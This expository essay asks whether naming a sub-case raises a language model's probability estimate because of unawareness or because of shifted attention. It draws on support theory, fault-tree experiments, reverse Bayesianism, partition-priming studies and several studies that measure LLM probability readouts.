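# Unawareness or shifted attention: why naming a sub-case raises a language model's probability estimate

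## What an unpacking effect is and what the two explanations claim

The unpacking effect is a change, usually a rise, in the judged probability of an event when its description names some of the ways it could happen. Psychologists first observed such effects in people. In one experiment, participants estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States comes from natural causes. Other participants, asked about the parts of that category, gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes. These three parts cover exactly the same deaths as "natural causes", but their estimates add up to 73%.

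The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Language models' probability estimates for future events also change depending on how an event is described.

Suppose someone asks a model how likely a web service is to have an outage next month, and the model gives a probability of 20%. When asked instead about an outage from "an expired security certificate or any other cause", the model gives 26%. (A security certificate is a file that proves a website's identity to browsers, which refuse to connect if it has expired.) The first question uses a packed description, which gives the event as a whole. The second uses an unpacked description, which names one sub-case, the expired certificate,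 and covers everything else with a residual, "any other cause". Because of the residual, both questions cover exactly the same outages, so at least one of the answers must be wrong, but nothing so far shows which.

### Adding up parts and listing them

The natural-causes figures come from asking about each part in a separate question, summing the answers and comparing the sum with a judgment of the whole. The judgments are subadditive if the whole is lower than the sum and superadditive if it is higher. The outage example instead compares the answers to two questions that differ only in whether they list a sub-case. Writers often call both comparisons "unpacking", but they can give different results.

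*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) compares the two on one scale. Support theory assigns every description a weight, which it then converts into a probability. The weight of "homicide" should be no greater than the weight of "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", and that weight should be no greater than the sum of the two sub-cases' separate weights. Either difference may be zero. A gap like the one between 58% and 73% combines both differences, so it doesn't show how much listing the sub-cases alone would have raised the estimate.

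Part of the excess in a sum can come from adding up a small overestimate in each part. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found this in Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. They gave it 160 short texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels, and asked about each label separately. The three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and an overestimate of just under five points per label accounted for the whole excess. In this respect, Jev resembles the people in the mortality experiment. But when asked whether the label was "either A or B", Jev gave a probability five points lower on average than when asked whether it was "not C", although the two questions describe the same event. Support theory predicts the opposite. This test differs from the outage question because it compares a list with a negation and has no residual, but it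 shows that a model can be subadditive even when listing the parts doesn't raise its estimate.

Naming sub-cases can also lower people's estimates. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes an earlier result in which students thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from "a natural cause". In the paper's own experiment, 162 first-year students judged, for example, how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals hates some types of pets. The packed wording averaged 56.2. Naming a representative sub-case ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") barely changed the average, to 57.3, while naming an unrepresentative one (horses) lowered it to 44.6. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman,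 Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) reports the same pattern. The definition therefore has to say "usually a rise", and how often a rise occurs depends on which sub-cases the experimenter picks.

### Reading a probability from a model

A model can yield several probabilities for the same question, whereas a person who says "20%" has given only one. The model's number depends on the readout, which is the method the researcher uses to get a probability from it.

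The simplest readout is a number the model writes. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, told models to end their answer with a line giving the probability as a percentage, which a program then extracted. Models tend to write only a few different values. Li and colleagues collected 960 written probabilities from the open model Qwen3.8-27B and found only eight distinct values, with 5% and 95% making up 70% of the answers. With so few values in use, a small real shift can leave the written number unchanged or make it jump to the next common value.

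Another readout uses token probabilities. Models write in small pieces called tokens, and before writing each one they compute a probability for every token they could produce. The researcher asks a yes-or-no question, reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply, and rescales them to sum to one. This gives a much finer number, but it can be a strange one, because the model may have been about to begin its reply with another word. On nearly 30% of the "either A or B" questions, Qwen3.8-27B put less than 0.8 of its probability on the two answer words together.

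The remaining readout is a choice among options. The model sees a list and returns a probability for each entry, and these sum to one by construction. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Asked where a guitar stood relative to a dog, one model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into a single option, that option got 0.31, and the model picked "center". Across 3,427 merged options, "A or B" received on average 11.5 points less than A and B had received as separate entries. This effect, in which probabilities change with how a list divides up the possibilities even though the facts stay the same, is called partition dependence. An experiment that tests unpacking by adding options to a list will also measure partition dependence.

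These differences are large enough to reverse a finding. The probabilities that a label applies and that it does not apply should sum to one. For Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues found that the first-token probabilities summed to 0.26 less than one on average, while the written ones summed to 0.05 more. The words around the question also affect the result. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured how probable models' existing answers to factual questions were after different prompts. The mean probability rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer along with a stated confidence. The study covered factual answers, not forecasts, but the same precaution applies to the outage question. Its two wordings need the same readout and the same instructions, down to the punctuation, because otherwise the six-point difference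 may have nothing to do with certificates.

### Fresh conversations, repeated samples

Psychologists usually give the packed and unpacked wordings to separate groups. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, did this when they asked about an Italian businessman travelling to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". For a model, the equivalent of a separate group is a fresh conversation. If the longer outage question follows the shorter one in the same chat, the model still has its earlier answer of 20% in context and may repeat it to stay consistent. Jhang sent almost every question as an independent call for a similar reason, since asking for related probabilities together makes the logical constraint between them visible in the prompt.

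The reverse order is no safer, because a certificate mentioned early stays in the text the model reads. *Lost with a Map* (2026) gave eight models a value, later replaced it, and measured how much the original mention still mattered. That mention still favoured the old value by at least 4.73 units on a logarithmic scale, a factor of more than a hundred in the odds. Not every system needs the precaution. Jev's answers changed no more when Li and colleagues put all ten questions about a text into one request than when they repeated a request.

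Even identical requests can return different numbers, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes two causes. The first is that the software is normally set to draw each token at random, according to the computed probabilities. The second is that the computed probabilities themselves shift slightly depending on the other requests in the same batch and the hardware that handles them. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this second kind of variation is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A first-token answer of 20% or 26% is at the lower end of that range.

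How much this matters varies. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) requested 6,075 forecasts three times each and found that about 96% of the variance was between survey responses, with little between repeats. That is reassuring, but the percentage depends on how widely the forecasts differ from one another, and it doesn't show whether a six-point difference on one question is large. Jev's repeated answers differed by 1.2 points on average, which would make a six-point rise stand out. For an unfamiliar model, the only way to know is to ask the question many times in each wording and compare the averages.

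### The two explanations

Suppose the rise survives all of this. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) gives two reasons why naming a possibility might raise a doctor's estimate. Naming it can remind the doctor of something overlooked, or make a possibility the doctor already had in mind more salient. Both are also possible explanations for the rise in the model's estimate.

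According to the unawareness explanation, the 20% estimate did not include expired certificates. The longer question mentioned them, and the estimate rose because it now covered one more way for the service to fail.

According to the attention explanation, the 20% estimate already included expired certificates as part of "an outage", and the longer question only made the model give that possibility more weight.

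The medical experiments show how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50%. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The first group might have forgotten appendicitis, or thought of it but given it too low a probability, and the researchers allowed for both. In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians each judged the probability of one of four prognoses for a heart attack patient: dying in hospital, dying within the year, living between one and ten years, or living longer. The averages summed to 164%. Doctors are unlikely to forget that a patient might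 live for five years, and the researchers attributed this result to attention. Neither experiment has the form of the outage question, because the first compares two lists of options and the second adds up separate answers.

Leaving a possibility out is also different from thinking it unlikely. An engineer whose certificates renew automatically might put the risk of an expiry at one in a thousand and include that small risk in an estimate for an outage. A new colleague who has never heard of certificates would leave them out. Both could estimate 20%, but only the colleague would learn of a new way to fail from a longer question that mentions expired certificates. A language model's training text almost certainly included expired certificates, so the unawareness explanation has to be that the model left them out of a particular estimate, not that it couldn't describe them if asked.

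The attention explanation uses "attention" in the psychologist's sense: how much a possibility counts in the final judgment. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network with an operation also called attention. As the network processes each token, this operation computes weights that determine how much information it draws from each of the tokens before it. Any added word, even "please", changes those weights for the text that follows. Transformer attention would therefore shift under either explanation, so measuring a shift would not favour one over the other.

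The two explanations call for different remedies when someone has to act on the estimate. If the model leaves causes out, the user should supply them, and 26% is probably the better figure, though perhaps still too low if other causes are missing. If naming a cause merely shifts weight towards it, naming more causes would make the estimate worse, and whoever writes the question could raise the estimate by choosing what to mention. The remedy would then be neutral wording. Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether a woman with a fever and a headache should have a CT scan of the head. When the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended the scan; when the notes also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. They advised clinicians to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities at similar levels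 of detail. That is workable with five diagnoses, but the operator of a web service rarely has a complete list of what could go wrong, and so has to decide whether to mention the certificate in the question.

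## The case for unawareness

Supporters of the unawareness explanation assume that a judge, human or machine, has only a coarse picture of what might happen, and that naming a sub-case adds detail to it. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, describe a consumer choosing between two health insurance contracts. One lists a $500 charge to the patient for "surgery". The other lists $500 for "laminotomy" (an operation on the spine) and $500 for "other surgeries". Both give the same cover, but the consumer may be willing to pay more for the contract that mentions laminotomies. Perhaps she had never heard of the operation, or didn't think of it when she read "surgery". After reading the word, she thinks it more likely that she will need surgery of some kind.

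A picture can fall short by leaving something out or by not dividing things finely enough. Dietrich's *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (2018) illustrates this with a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner's picture is incomplete if it leaves out the possibility of a tsunami. A picture that includes tsunamis but not the direction they might come from is coarse, though it still covers every tsunami.

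In the outage question, mentioning certificates would correct an incomplete picture. But if the model's idea of "an outage" is merely coarse, dividing outages into kinds is no reason to think outages are more likely overall.

A person can reason badly from a coarse description of the possibilities and get a probability wrong. Ahn and Ergin recall the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who put the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin at 2/3. He counted three possibilities (heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, no heads) and treated them as equally likely. But "heads on the first toss" contains two sequences, heads-heads and heads-tails. Listing them separately gives four equally likely possibilities and raises the estimate to the correct 3/4, although d'Alembert's three possibilities already covered every sequence.

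### Missing branches in a fault tree

The best-known evidence for unawareness comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. The study's tree showed why a car might not start. The full version had seven branches: battery charge, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". More specific causes appeared under the branches. Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

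Other participants saw a version without three of the branches. Cars still fail for the missing reasons, so those cases now belonged under "all other problems". Participants with the full diagram had put 7.8 cases in that category and 39 in the three branches missing from the shortened one. The group with the shortened diagram should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems". They put 14 there and moved most of the missing cases to the remaining branches. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still put only about half of the correct number under "all other problems".

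We would expect this if people estimate a residual from whatever comes to mind. "All other problems" covers ignition faults, but a participant who doesn't think of ignition faults won't include them in the estimate. The doctors who gave "none of the above" too low a probability when it had to cover appendicitis may have done so for the same reason. A web service's operator who relies on a packed estimate runs a similar risk, because the words "any other cause" don't name the causes.

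The result with mechanics also supports only a weak form of unawareness. As Ahn and Ergin point out, the mechanics had surely heard of the faults in the missing branches, so they must have overlooked them. Whether overlooking a known possibility counts as unawareness is a separate dispute. Two other findings fit the unawareness explanation less well. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the diagram, throughout or under some branches, had only small effects. If people were missing many specific causes, more detail should have helped them considerably. The researchers also found that a branch seemed more important to people when the diagram showed it as two branches, which can happen without anyone learning of a new cause.

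Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested forgetting against two other explanations for low estimates of "all other problems", ambiguity and credibility. The categories are ambiguous if, for instance, a participant who sees no ignition branch puts a worn spark plug under "other engine problems". The estimate for "all other problems" is then too low even though the participant remembered the spark plug. Credibility matters if participants trust the diagram to include every common cause and so assume that omitted causes are rare. A single low estimate is consistent with all three explanations. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and, to isolate forgetting, separately recorded the causes that participants came up with.

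### Familiar and unfamiliar quantities

If naming possibilities works by filling in a coarse picture, it should matter less to people whose picture is already detailed. Fox and Clemen (2005) found this pattern in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They asked business students at Duke University how likely it was that recent graduates' salaries fell into various ranges. How finely the questionnaire divided the ranges strongly affected the students' answers about Harvard Law School graduates, but had much less effect on their answers about graduates of their own programme. The division also affected their estimates for the Jakarta stock index, which they also knew little about.

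Unawareness easily explains this. A Duke student has heard what last year's class earned and already has a detailed idea of the salaries, so the list of ranges adds little. The same student has no such idea of lawyers' pay and gets one from the list. If naming a possibility only drew attention to it, there would be less reason to expect a difference between Duke and Harvard, unless knowledge also makes people less susceptible to the wording.

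But plain ignorance could produce the same gradient. Everyone knows that a lawyer might earn between $90,000 and $110,000, and the ranges on each questionnaire covered every possible salary. The students lacked information about which ranges were likely. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an ignorance prior, which gives every listed range the same probability, and then adjust it too little. On this account, the list affects people who know the subject less because they have reason to adjust further, not because they are aware of more possibilities. Fox and Clemen also argue that forgetting, ambiguous categories and guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot together explain all of the partition dependence they observed.

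In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that the grouping of options also affects how people divide money among beneficiaries or choose from a menu. Here too, the effect was smaller for people with relevant experience. Participants could see all the options, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference.

Ahn and Ergin accept that a coarse picture cannot explain every case. In one experiment they cite, people judged whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. Their answers changed depending on whether they thought of the other days as a group or one by one, though it is unlikely that anyone was unaware of those days. According to FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a directory of replications, Ding and Feldman mostly reproduced the original paper's findings in 2025,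 with weaker effects.

An experiment to separate unawareness from ignorance would have to vary whether people had thought of a sub-case while holding constant what they knew about its likelihood. The fault tree comes closer to this than the salary question, because a list of mechanical faults can be incomplete in a way that a list of salary ranges cannot.

### Choices that would reveal unawareness

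Economists have tried to define unawareness by what people choose. It is hard to distinguish someone who has never thought of an event from someone who considers it impossible, because both will ignore it. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee's remark that many readers regard unawareness as another name for a belief with probability zero, then gives a test to distinguish the two.

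The test uses null events. An event is null for someone if changing what they would receive in that event never changes their choices. If you are certain it won't rain, rain is null for you, and you won't pay anything for an umbrella. "No rain" is not null, because you care what you receive when it stays dry. For someone who is unaware of an event, both the event and its negation are null. They consider neither, so payments that depend on either don't affect their choices.

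Schipper's example is a buyer of a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. The buyer can choose among three long contracts that differ only in one clause:

- Under contract 1, the buyer pays for the lawsuit if it happens.
- Under contract 2, the seller pays for it.
- Under contract 3, the seller pays for it, but the buyer owes the seller compensation if there is no lawsuit.

A buyer who is sure there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but rejects contract 3, which would cost extra for nothing. A buyer who is sure there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 but rejects contract 1. A buyer who is indifferent among all three cannot be assigning the lawsuit probability zero, because that would mean being sure there will be no lawsuit and so rejecting contract 3. By Schipper's criterion, this buyer is unaware of the lawsuit.

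The test depends on the buyer missing the clause. Schipper notes that if reading a contract makes the buyer aware of what is in it, choices can reveal very little about unawareness. This is a serious obstacle to using the test on language models. If a researcher offered a model three service agreements that differed only in who pays for an expired certificate, the agreements would put the certificate into the model's input. Even if the model then distinguished between the agreements perfectly, it might still have left certificates out of its original 20% estimate.

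Ahn and Ergin observe that an experimenter cannot make a person forget an event after mentioning it, so the experimenter can only observe choices under more and more detailed descriptions. Models have an advantage over people here because the researcher can open a fresh conversation, although that still doesn't show what went into the answer to the shorter question.

### Revising probabilities after noticing something new

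If the model did leave certificates out, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, doesn't determine how far its estimate should rise when it notices them. The rule covers eliminating possibilities, not adding them. When evidence rules some possibilities out, the probabilities of the remaining ones grow in proportion, so their ratios stay the same. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when a judge notices a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones shrink in proportion, so their ratios again stay the same.

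Here is how the rule would work if the model had considered only two causes of an outage:

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 12% | 11.1% |
| Faulty software update | 8% | 7.4% |
| Expired certificate | not considered | 7.5% |
| No outage | 80% | 74% |
| Any outage | 20% | 26% |

Each of the old probabilities is multiplied by 0.925, so hardware failure is still one and a half times as likely as a faulty update. The rule does not determine the 7.5%, which has to come from the model's information about certificates. But if the total rises from 20% to 26% and the ratios stay the same, the new possibility's probability must be exactly 7.5%.

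This lets us check whether unawareness is a plausible cause of a given rise. An engineer who puts the risk of an expired certificate at one in a thousand should raise an estimate of 20% only to 20.08% when reminded of it. If a model puts that risk at 1% when asked directly, unawareness can account for only 0.8 points of a 6-point rise, and the other 5.2 need a different explanation.

Under Karni and Vierø's rule, naming a sub-case should not raise the estimate if the judge's picture was coarse but complete. If "outage" and "no outage" already cover everything, splitting "outage" into kinds leaves the ratio between them at one to four, and the estimate stays at 20%. Ahn and Ergin's model allows a rise in this case because it describes how people actually respond to descriptions. As in support theory, the weights of two parts need not add up to the weight of the whole. Dietrich derives a rule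 similar to reverse Bayesianism from conditions on rational choice. It applies both to judges who learn to draw finer distinctions and to judges who discover missing possibilities, and it requires only that the events the change leaves intact keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

Philosophers have found cases in which keeping the old ratios seems wrong. Anna Mahtani, in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021), imagines a guest at a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as the guest knows, Bob is the only tenant, so "the singer is a tenant" also has a probability of one half. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. The guest now cannot preserve both ratios. If Bob and the landlord remain equally likely, "a tenant" must become more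 likely than "the landlord", because it includes both Bob and the other tenant. If "a tenant" and "the landlord" remain equally likely, Bob must become less likely than the landlord. Mahtani argues that no plausible way of limiting the rule to some of the old propositions gives the right results.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson raise a different objection in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). In their example, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, go into your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you, which you had not thought of. Good friends plan parties together, so this possibility changes the significance of what you saw and makes an affair less likely relative to friendship.

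The outage question could work in the same way. The mention of an expired certificate might suggest that the operator neglects routine maintenance, which would be a reason to raise the probability of a faulty update too. A rise larger than the certificate's own probability would then be compatible with both unawareness and good reasoning. The 7.5% calculation helps to spot suspicious rises, but a judge who fails it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

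Some evidence suggests that people follow the rule. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2020), Christoph Becker and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants encountered events they had not foreseen, and found no systematic departure from the old ratios. The same participants did make well-known errors in ordinary Bayesian updating. However, they saw the unforeseen events happen, whereas the longer outage question only mentions an expired certificate as a possibility.

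An observed surprise can require a much larger revision than the mention of a sub-case. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, model an agent whose observations contradict every causal theory the agent holds. Their example is a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. Local people begin to breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The governor could be described as unaware that anyone might breed snakes, but adding that possibility to a list of causes isn't enough, because the governor's whole account of what the bounty does has turned out to be false. *Unintended Consequences* also describes a tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise and believes that the sun would not rise without it. The tribe never skips the ritual, so it never observes anything that contradicts this belief. An operator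 whose certificates have never expired could likewise keep overlooking them.

### Suspecting that the list is incomplete

A sensible judge may know that some causes are missing from their list without knowing which. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) develops a theory of such people. In the outage example, a judge might give hardware failure 12%, a faulty update 8% and "something I haven't thought of" another 6%, and so answer 26% to the packed question. When the longer question mentions certificates, the judge can move some of the 6% to them and answer 26% again.

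A judge who is unaware of a sub-case can still show no unpacking effect if they reserved enough probability for unknown causes. The fault-tree participants reserved only 14 cases out of 100 when they needed about 47. If naming a sub-case doesn't raise a judge's estimate, that is therefore weak evidence that the judge had already thought of it.

Mentioning a sub-case can also change the reserve. Someone who realises they forgot certificates may wonder what else they forgot and set aside more for unknown causes. Their estimate would then rise by more than the certificates' share. Or they may feel they have found the missing cause and reduce the reserve. If the reserve can change freely enough, unawareness is compatible with a large rise, a small one or none, so a test needs an independent estimate of how much the judge had set aside.

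### Language models and suspicious coincidences

The closest example in language models of a coarse picture that a prompt fills in comes from *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025). They used a guessing game in which a computer program produces numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees a few numbers, such as 2, 16 and 4, and says whether the program would also produce 12, which fits the rule "even numbers" but not "powers of two". People tend to favour the narrower rule, because a program that could produce any even number would be unlikely to produce only powers of two by chance.

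Bayes' rule makes this exact. If the program picks each number at random from the *h* that fit its rule, the probability of a particular series of *n* numbers is 1/*h*ⁿ. Up to 100, there are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two. A player who considers only these two rules, and thinks them equally likely at first, should favour "powers of two" by 50/7, or about 7 to 1, after seeing the single number 2. After three powers of two, the odds are (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1, and the probability that 12 fits the rule has fallen from 12% to 0.3%. A player who never thinks of powers of two can't make this inference and will go on accepting 12.

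The researchers gave the game to five models that are now old (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). They also built a version with cities, where the rule might be "European cities" or "cities in the northern hemisphere". When the prompt contained only the task, the models mostly did not move towards the narrower rule as they saw more examples. Llama answered "yes" to 85% of the number questions, compared with 24% for people.

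A different prompt first listed the properties of every number involved, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. Most of the models then began to favour the narrowest rule as the examples accumulated, and GPT-4o's behaviour in the number game closely matched people's. The other models improved less consistently, and Gemma showed no clear pattern.

GPT-4o could identify the numbers' properties without the list. When the researchers asked it separately whether particular numbers had particular properties, it scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false "yes" answers. Yet it made little use of this information, such as which numbers were powers of two, until the prompt stated it. The unawareness explanation requires that models can have information without making much use of it. GPT-4o also improved when the prompt contained two worked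 examples of reasoning from a number's properties but no list of properties for the new numbers.

The experiment still differs from the outage question. The models answered "yes" or "no", so the results contain no probability that could rise, and the prompt described the possibilities in general, whereas the outage question names one sub-case beside a residual. The list also covered the number in question. A model that reads that 64 and 96 are even and that 49 is odd has most of what it needs to decide whether 49 belongs with them, and could answer correctly by matching words. The many "yes" answers to the plain prompt might come from a tendency to agree, which would hide any rule the model had inferred.

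A yes-or-no answer also cannot show whether the model left a rule out or considered it and gave it too little weight. The attention explanation fits the second case, in which the list of properties leads the model to give more weight to a rule it had already considered. GPT-4o's results offer slight evidence for this, because even with the plain prompt the model began to favour the narrower rule slightly after three or four numbers. It would have had no reason to do so if it had left that rule out.

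## The case for shifted attention

People can know about a possibility, have it in mind, and still give it too little weight because a question includes it only under a general term. Under the attention explanation, expired certificates got too little weight in the 20% estimate for this reason.

### Support theory and the weight of a description

Support theory expresses this idea in a formula. A judge compares a focal description *A*, such as "an outage", with an alternative *B*, such as "no outage". The judged probability of *A* is its share of their combined weight:

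P(*A*, *B*) = s(*A*) / [s(*A*) + s(*B*)]

Here s is a description's weight, or "support", which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the judge. If "an outage" has a weight of 20 and "no outage" has a weight of 80, the probability of an outage is 20%. If the longer question raises the estimate to 26% and "no outage" keeps its weight of 80, the unpacked description must have a weight of about 28.1.

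The extra 8.1 units of support might come from a reminder, or they might come from shifted attention. Tversky and Koehler wrote, in a passage that Ahn and Ergin quote, that "the explicit mention of an outcome tends to enhance its salience" and so its support. Suppose certificates supplied 1 of the original 20 units and the other causes keep their 19. Naming certificates has then raised their support from 1 to 9.1, although the judge has learned nothing about them.

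Examples that only salience could explain are hard to find. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky, who revised the theory in 1997, asked one group how likely it was that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the chance of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", and its median estimate was higher. But a hung jury is easy to forget, so the estimate could equally have been higher because the wording reminded people of that outcome.

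Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, studied situations in which the judge knows every possibility from the start, such as the Oscar for best picture after the five nominees have been announced. Someone judging whether film A will win must weigh it against "not A", a residual that contains the other four films. Brenner and Koehler write the residual's weight as the sum of the four films' own weights, each multiplied by a "local weight". They interpret a film's local weight as how much the judge considers or attends to that film when evaluating the residual.

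Suppose all five films are equally strong, with a weight of 10 each. A judge who counts every rival in full gives film A a probability of 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, and five such judgments add up to 100%. If the judge gives each rival a local weight of 0.7, film A gets 10/(10 + 28), or 26%, and the five judgments add up to 132%.

People's judgments tend to add up to more than 100% in such cases. In an experiment by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, participants read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. The total was higher when the description gave more incriminating information about all five. The participants had just read about every suspect, so forgetting is an unlikely cause. A general bias towards whichever suspect the question names is also an unlikely cause, because people's judgments usually add up to about 100% when they compare just two specific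 possibilities.

This is good evidence that known possibilities count for less inside a general category, but it comes from adding separate answers, not from naming a case beside a residual. The formula also cannot fully distinguish the two explanations. A judge who forgets a film gives it a local weight of zero, and one who barely thinks about it might give it 0.1. Both would raise their estimate of the residual if someone named the film.

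### The number of cells on the list

Support theory's formula compares two descriptions. Ahn and Ergin generalise it to a list of any length. If the list has cells *E*₁ to *E*ₙ and each cell *E*ᵢ has a weight ν(*E*ᵢ), the judged probability of a cell is

ν(*E*ᵢ) / [ν(*E*₁) + … + ν(*E*ₙ)]

If the weight of every cell equalled the sum of the weights of its parts, it would not matter how anyone divided the list. Ahn and Ergin drop this requirement, so "an expired certificate" and "any other outage" can together have more weight as two cells than "an outage" has as one.

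One reason for the extra weight might be that people are drawn towards an ignorance prior, as Fox and Clemen suggested for the salary estimates. A simple way to write this is as a mixture:

judged probability = λ × (*k*/*n*) + (1 − λ) × belief

The list has *n* cells, of which *k* belong to the event. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards equal probabilities. "Belief" is the probability the judge would give if the list had no influence.

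Suppose an operator believes there is a 10% chance of an outage next month, and λ is 0.2. A three-cell list contains hardware failure, any other outage and no outage. A five-cell list also names faulty updates and expired certificates.

| Cell | Belief | Three-cell list | Five-cell list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 5% | 10.7% | 8% |
| Faulty update | 2% | under "any other outage" | 5.6% |
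| Expired certificate | 1% | under "any other outage" | 4.8% |
| Any other outage | 2% | 10.7% | 5.6% |
| No outage | 90% | 78.7% | 76% |
| All outages | 10% | 21.3% | 24% |

On the three-cell list, two of the three cells are outages, so the ignorance prior for an outage is 66.7% and the judged probability is 0.2 × 66.7 + 0.8 × 10, or 21.3%. On the five-cell list, four of the five cells are outages, so the prior is 80% and the judged probability is 24%. The operator believes throughout that an expired certificate has a 1% chance of causing an outage, but judges the chance to be 4.8% once that cause has its own cell. The judged probability of a hardware failure falls from 10.7% to 8%, even though the total for outages rises.

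Splitting the alternative, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If the five-cell list also split "no outage" into "normal service" and "slow service", four of the six cells would be outages and the estimate would drop back to 21.3%. Unpacking the alternative likewise lowered the probability of the focal description in the experiments in *Support Theory*.

Ahn and Ergin's formula produces this mixture when the weight of each of *n* cells is its believed probability *p* plus a fixed bonus *c*. The formula then gives (*p* + *c*)/(1 + *nc*), which is the mixture with λ = *nc*/(1 + *nc*). With a bonus of 0.05, λ is 0.13 for three cells and 0.2 for five, so a longer list pulls the estimates more strongly toward 1/*n*.

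Salience and the ignorance prior are both forms of the attention explanation as defined here, because neither makes the judge aware of a new possibility. A salient case gains weight from the evidence for it, so naming a far-fetched cause should raise the estimate only a little, whereas the ignorance prior adds as much for a far-fetched cause as for a common one.

### Judgments about familiar days

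The clearest evidence that dividing the possibilities differently can by itself change a probability estimate comes from Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich's 2003 experiment about the hottest day of the week. They asked some participants how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, although neither question listed the days.

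The ignorance prior is 1/2 for the first wording and 1/7 for the second. Across this question and two similar ones, about a sports league and a share price, 49% of answers to the second kind of wording matched the lower prior, compared with 19% of answers to the first kind.

Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated the experiment with 603 Americans. The median estimate for Sunday was 23.75% with the first wording and 15% with the second. Everyone already knows that next week has a Monday, so unawareness cannot plausibly explain the difference.

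In another question from the study, which is closer to the outage example, participants estimated the probability that the warmest day would fall on a weekday. The ignorance prior is 1/2 if they think of two possibilities, weekday or weekend, and 5/7 if they think of seven days. The average estimate rose from 56.8% to 66.9% with the wording that suggested seven days, so that wording doesn't simply make people give lower numbers.

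The effect persisted when people had some evidence. Ding and Feldman's participants learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and read parts of a recommendation letter that described one applicant as cheerful and bright but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chance of getting an offer was 70% with the two-way wording and 50% with the wording that compared her with the other applicants.

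Wording had less effect on people's choices. Participants could take $10 for certain or receive $50 if IBM's share price rose by a greater percentage that day than any of the 29 others in a stock index. In the original study, 23% took the gamble with the two-way wording and 11% with the other. In the replication, 21% and 24% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The replication's choices were hypothetical, whereas some of the original participants received what they had chosen. Wording had no reliable effect on answers to the corresponding probability question about IBM either.

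These experiments show that rewording can change an estimate even when the judge is aware of everything. They don't test a named sub-case next to "any other cause", and a model that leaves out certificates could still produce the six-point rise. But they remove one argument for unawareness, that a judge with a complete picture would have no reason to change the estimate.

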